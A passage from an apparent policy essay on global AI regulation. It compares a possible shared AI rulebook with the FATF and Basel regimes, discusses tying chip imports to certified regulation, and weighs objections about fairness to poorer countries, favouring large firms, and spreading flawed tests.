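The FATF, which the G7 created in 1989, puts more direct pressure on countries. Its members review one another's laws and enforcement, and it publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. In 2000 it named 15 places as uncooperative, and many of them quickly changed their laws. Banks elsewhere check transactions with a listed country more closely or avoid them. Kida and Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that being on the FATF's milder "grey list" reduced a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. More than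 200 countries and territories have now committed to its standards.

By 2022, 76% of countries had laws and rules that the FATF judged satisfactory, up from 36% in 2012, but it found that far fewer used them effectively. The same could easily happen with AI rules if countries copy the text but never hire anyone who can test a model.

Brookings is right that both systems needed enforcement, but the pressure came mainly from something countries could not easily do without. Banks need access to New York and London. For a frontier developer, the closest equivalent may be advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting countries import these chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI. Many steps in the chip supply chain each depend on one to three companies, so there are few suppliers to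 supervise.

Control over chips could affect a developer that never sells in the American or European market, which a ban on sales cannot do. But it works only if training continues to need huge amounts of computing power, as Belfield acknowledges, and it does nothing about people who retrain a model they have already downloaded. China is unlikely to accept inspections in return for chips if it can make good enough ones itself. It may also see the offer as an extension of American export controls. The plan would therefore work better on smaller countries than on China, whose participation matters most.

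### Objections to common rules

Critics of global standards often object that rich countries write them and poor countries suffer the consequences. The FATF's record is good evidence for this. Most of the places on its list in 2000 were small states and territories that had no say in its rules, and some banks later responded to money-laundering rules by closing accounts that migrants used to send money home. An AI rulebook could do similar damage. If regulators required every hospital to use certified models, but certification tested them only in English and a few other large languages, a hospital in Ethiopia might have no certified model that worked well in Amharic.

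But poor countries also have more to gain from shared tests, because few of them could build something like Zero Energy. Without access to test results, they would have to trust the developer or do without the model. Kenya, Moldova and South Africa signed the September statement, which calls for countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The rulebook could meet much of the objection if richer members paid for tests in more languages and poorer countries could vote on the standards. It should also place the expensive duties on the developer, not on the clinic that uses the model.

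Common rules may also favour large companies. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Some of that gap may reflect better safety work, but large companies also have more staff to write reports, so rules based on paperwork would suit them. Belfield replies that a threshold based on training compute would limit the burden to five to ten very large companies, but such a threshold, like Hassabis's exemption for smaller developers, does not determine who writes the rules. Cohere signed the Paris Declaration two months after its chief executive accused the leading American developers of forming a cartel. So at least one smaller company will accept common principles when governments are involved and its largest rivals are not the only ones writing them.

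The most difficult objection is that a shared rulebook can spread a mistake around the world. The first Basel rules treated bonds from rich countries' governments as free of risk, so banks needed no capital against them. European rules kept this treatment for Greek bonds. When Greece restructured its debt in 2012, private investors lost more than half of the bonds' face value, and Greek banks needed rescuing. A flawed cyberattack test could similarly mislead every AI regulator that relied on it.

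Separate national rules could still share the same flaw, because regulators and companies copy one another. Anthropic's competitors adopted policies like its within months, without a common rulebook. With a shared test, researchers everywhere can at least look for the same flaw, and one correction can reach every country. The rulebook can also reduce the danger by setting a minimum and letting countries add their own tests. If a model passes the common test but fails Japan's, for example, the other members should have to explain why they still consider it safe.
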